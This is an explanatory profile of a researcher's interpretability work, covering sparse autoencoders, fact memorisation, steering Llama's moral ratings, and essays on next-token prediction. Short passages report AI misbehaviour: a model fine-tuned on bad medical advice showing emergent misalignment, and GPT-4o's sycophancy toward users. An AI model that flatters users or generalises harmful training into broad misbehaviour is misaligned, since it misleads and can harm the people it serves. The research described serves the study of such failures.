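Newgas's warning was about connections, however, and the evidence on those is less clear. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed connections between them. They still needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference. That was a tenth of the candidate connections, but far too many for a person to read.

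## What else has Newgas studied and argued about AI?

Newgas applied the main lesson of the U-AND network, that calculations can overlap across many neurons, to the harder problem of how language models memorise facts. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told him that the problem was "cursed". The work was one of several short projects from his 2025 sabbatical, most of which had negative or inconclusive results.

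### Memorised facts and multiplication

In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, Newgas describes training a toy network on true-or-false facts chosen at random and examining how it stored them. The task resembles factoring a matrix, because the network has to rebuild a grid of facts, written as 0s and 1s, from smaller matrices. How it does this depends on coincidences in the data. If two rows happen to agree almost everywhere, for example, the same weights can serve both, with a few corrections. Newgas concluded that such a circuit may have statistical regularities but no interpretable meaning, and that running the network is probably the only way to recover a fact from it. Real facts are less random than his, since a city's language and currency can often be predicted from its country, so his conclusion applies best to facts that can't be inferred from others.

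The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, so 10,000 random facts take about 5,000 parameters. He later learned that this was a standard result, and he found no theoretical construction that came close to it. Parameters usually occupy 16 or 32 bits each, and he thinks the gap helps explain why quantisation (storing parameters with fewer bits to save memory) does so little damage.

He also tested whether language models multiply in the way they seem to add. Subhash Kantamneni's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* had found that models store the numbers from 1 to 360 in a helix. The position along one direction grows steadily with the number, and several pairs of dimensions store the number as an angle, like the hand of a clock. The numbers 7 and 17 have the same angle on a clock with a period of 10, and adding two angles on that clock gives the last digit of the sum. Since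 log(ab) = log a + log b, a model that stored logarithms could multiply the same way.

Newgas adapted Kantamneni's code and found a direction that tracks the logarithm of a number. But he found no significant effect from removing it, and no sign of logarithms stored as angles. As with the XORs that Marks found, a probe can detect information that the model may never use. Newgas now thinks that models probably multiply in some other way. ReLU networks can't easily compute logarithms and exponentials, and products are often too large to fit in a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A period of 10 is useful for many things besides addition because it picks out the last digit, but logarithms have no similarly natural period.

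### Sparse autoencoders

When a model stores features in superposition, its individual neurons don't show what those features are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover them. Newgas, in *An Introduction to SAEs and their Variants for Mech Interp*, explains the method and its problems. The SAE takes a layer's activations x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

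x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z has many more entries than x, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z, pushes most of those entries to 0. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction in the activations and, ideally, to one feature.

The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. If only one feature is on, with strength a, and the SAE has learned its direction exactly, as an arrow of length 1, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest when z = a − λ/2, so the SAE's value for the feature is too low by λ/2. TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage because they keep only the K largest entries and so don't need the penalty.

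Sparsity can also distort the features an SAE learns. The word "elephant" starts with E, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active entries. An SAE can use only one by including the first letter in its entry for "elephant" and learning a second entry for the other words that start with E. Anyone using the second entry to detect words starting with E would miss "elephant", a problem known as feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs counter splitting by training nested SAEs together, so that the smallest keeps the broad features.

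Newgas also doubts whether the features SAEs find really belong to the model. These features can change between training runs. Other methods also work better for many tasks, which led Google DeepMind to deprioritize SAE research. An SAE describes only what a layer contains. Transcoders come closer to addressing the question Newgas asked about U-AND, because they predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's and so model the computation in between.

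Newgas tried one alternative himself after Patrick Leask gave him an advance copy of a paper on ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations), a similar method that is much easier to train. He extended Leask's code to crosscoders, which find features shared by several layers or models, and improved the reconstruction loss by 10%. According to *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, he stopped because he couldn't convince himself that the features were good enough to justify more time.

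### Steering moral judgements

Researchers can also use SAE features to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while it runs. At a weekend hackathon, Newgas, Sinem Erisken and Pandelis Mouratoglou tried steering the moral judgements of Meta's Llama models, and their paper came third.

The longer write-up, *Do No Harm?* (2025), covers Llama 3.1 and 3.3, each with 70 billion parameters. The models rated moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some justified harming one person to help many, and others concerned caring equally about everyone. People typically score around 4 on the statements about harm, while the Llama models scored between 2 and 3.

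The team steered the models with features that responded to words such as "moral" and "empathy", using a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than Llama 3.1, and its answers about harm moved less than its answers about impartiality. A feature's label was a poor guide to its effect, since one feature labelled as "fairness" might shift the answers a lot and another hardly at all. The team suggests that newer models have more robust ethical frameworks. But Llama 3.3 was also more confident in its answers, and the same amount of steering moves a confident answer less, whether or not the confidence comes from a robust ethical framework.

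In a more revealing test, the team inverted the statements. One original statement was that it is permissible to manipulate and publicly humiliate someone to stop them harming countless innocents. The inverted version was that it is necessary to risk that harm rather than manipulate and humiliate the person. Anyone who rejects the first should accept the second, so the team reversed the scale for the inverted statements. Llama's scores on most of them then went from low to high, and steering had more effect.

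The team sees this as evidence of a more nuanced ethical framework, but there is a simpler explanation. If a model answers 2 to both versions, the first is scored as 2 and the second as 8 − 2 = 6. A model that disagreed with every statement accepting some harm would produce the same pattern without weighing the two harms.

### Minor projects

After his sabbatical, Newgas worked with Redwood Research through MATS on an evaluation setting for AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy. He also kept up smaller projects. In *Claude is a Ravenclaw*, Newgas (2025) gave 17 chatbots an online quiz that sorts people into the four houses of Harry Potter's school. He asked each question 20 times and used the answers to simulate how often each house would get the highest score. Ravenclaw, the house for clever pupils, came first for 14 models. Newgas writes that Claude 3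 Opus favoured Gryffindor, but his table gives it 48.7% for Gryffindor and 50.6% for Ravenclaw.

The joke led to a small experiment. A commenter suggested testing models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Newgas gave the quiz to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

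| Model | Gryffindor | Hufflepuff | Ravenclaw | Slytherin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad medical advice | 1.6% | 6.6% | 90.1% | 1.7% |

Slytherin, which produces most of the villains, barely gained. The larger change was from Hufflepuff to Ravenclaw, but its size is uncertain. In a comment, Newgas reported 71.0% Ravenclaw and 29.0% Hufflepuff for the original model, though he said a repeat run had shown the same general direction. The simulation also exaggerates small differences, because a house with a slight but steady lead wins almost every time. At least for this model, the quiz is a poor test for misalignment.

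Developers use capital letters to stress instructions to chatbots, as in "you MUST NOT". In another project, Newgas looked for a way to adjust the emphasis on each instruction smoothly. He tried to find a direction in the model that represents upper case and added it to selected words. Early results were promising, but in a more advanced model any steering made the text less prominent, presumably because it produced activations unlike those the model normally handles. A second attempt, using a direction learned from training data, did no better.

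One reader liked these projects but found it hard to call them safety research, because they seemed mainly useful for improving general machine-learning skills. That is fair for some of them, such as a fast version of Conway's Game of Life for graphics cards, which Newgas himself described mainly as engineering practice. It is less fair to the emphasis project, which could have given developers finer control over a model's behaviour. A reader of his earlier round-up had welcomed it because failures are common and should be written about more. The same reader would have liked to hear about more embarrassing mistakes. The reader also objected to the word "failed", since each project had a write-up and code, and Newgas called the next batch "minor" instead.

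By the end of 2025, Newgas had joined Timaeus, an AI safety organisation whose research includes developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. He represented Timaeus at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where he also presented a poster at the interpretability workshop (Newgas, 2025).

### Prediction and the habits it leaves behind

In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, Newgas (2026) objects to the conclusions people draw from the phrase "next token prediction", such as the common claim that language models can't really think because they only predict the next token. He accepts the phrase as a description of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue existing text.

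Newgas argues that a model considers more than the next word. In pre-training, the calculations on each token also feed into the predictions of later tokens, and training adjusts them to help with all these predictions. A calculation that is useless for the next token can therefore still be worth learning. Newgas compares the model to a driver who makes one turn at a time but has already planned a route. His favourite evidence is Anthropic's work on rhyming poems, in which researchers found structures that a model used to plan its rhymes and changed its behaviour by altering them.

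His main argument concerns reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training. The model writes whole responses, with no correct next token to predict, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Newgas credits this stage with much of the behaviour that people call intelligent, and says it can train models to superhuman ability because it depends less on the quality of the training data.

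A commenter replied that people who use the phrase aren't denying that reinforcement learning exists. They mean that pre-training still explains many of the models' shortcomings, such as why their skills vary with the available data and why they are better at reproducing good solutions than at being creative. Newgas's point about superhuman ability partly answers the creativity claim, but his post doesn't address whether pre-training leaves lasting weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers a similar objection by arguing that people are next-sensation predictors on the same level that models are next-token predictors. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks prediction rules out thought, but it doesn't explain uneven skills either.

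Newgas had already conceded much of the commenter's point. In *The Base Model Lens*, he attributes many of chatbots' stupid mistakes to habits from pre-training that later training failed to remove. (A base model is a model that has had only pre-training.) His main example is a well-known riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Newgas prints the original riddle, for which this answer is right, but models often give the same answer to altered versions for which it is wrong. He suggests that pre-training contains many copies of the original and few variants, so the model learns a reflex strong enough to override its reasoning. Models can give the stock answer even after identifying the change, which he takes as evidence that they don't simply lack the ability to reason about it.

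He explains other slips in the same way. Claude once claimed to be a physical person, and OpenAI's o3, while summarising a Reddit discussion, wrote "Many of you" as if it were addressing the participants. Pre-training can also leave useful skills that chatbots fail to use. Chatbots are very bad at picking a random number from 1 to 10, even though their training data includes long lists of random numbers. A model predicts those lists best by giving every digit the same probability. Newgas's remedy is to ask for 100 random digits and supply the first ten as the start of the answer, so that the model only has to continue a list.

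These explanations are plausible, but he doesn't test them, and he is inconsistent about how readily to use them. He starts by calling base-model behaviour one of the first theories to consider, but ends by recommending it only after other explanations, such as the model playing a character or having its own beliefs.

### Sycophancy and popularity

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Many users demanded the old model back. Newgas blamed much of the reaction on a botched launch that had left people with lower usage limits and weaker models. But he thought OpenAI could learn either that sycophancy is terrifying and the company should take pains to avoid it, or that a model's popularity depends more on sycophancy than on quality. He hoped the company would pick the right lesson.

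He then questioned whether the first lesson was the right one. He suggested that if companies competed for customers instead of racing to build more intelligent models, that might please people who want AI development to pause. He considered this unlikely, and after a reply he suggested only that companies might focus less on mathematics olympiads and coding.
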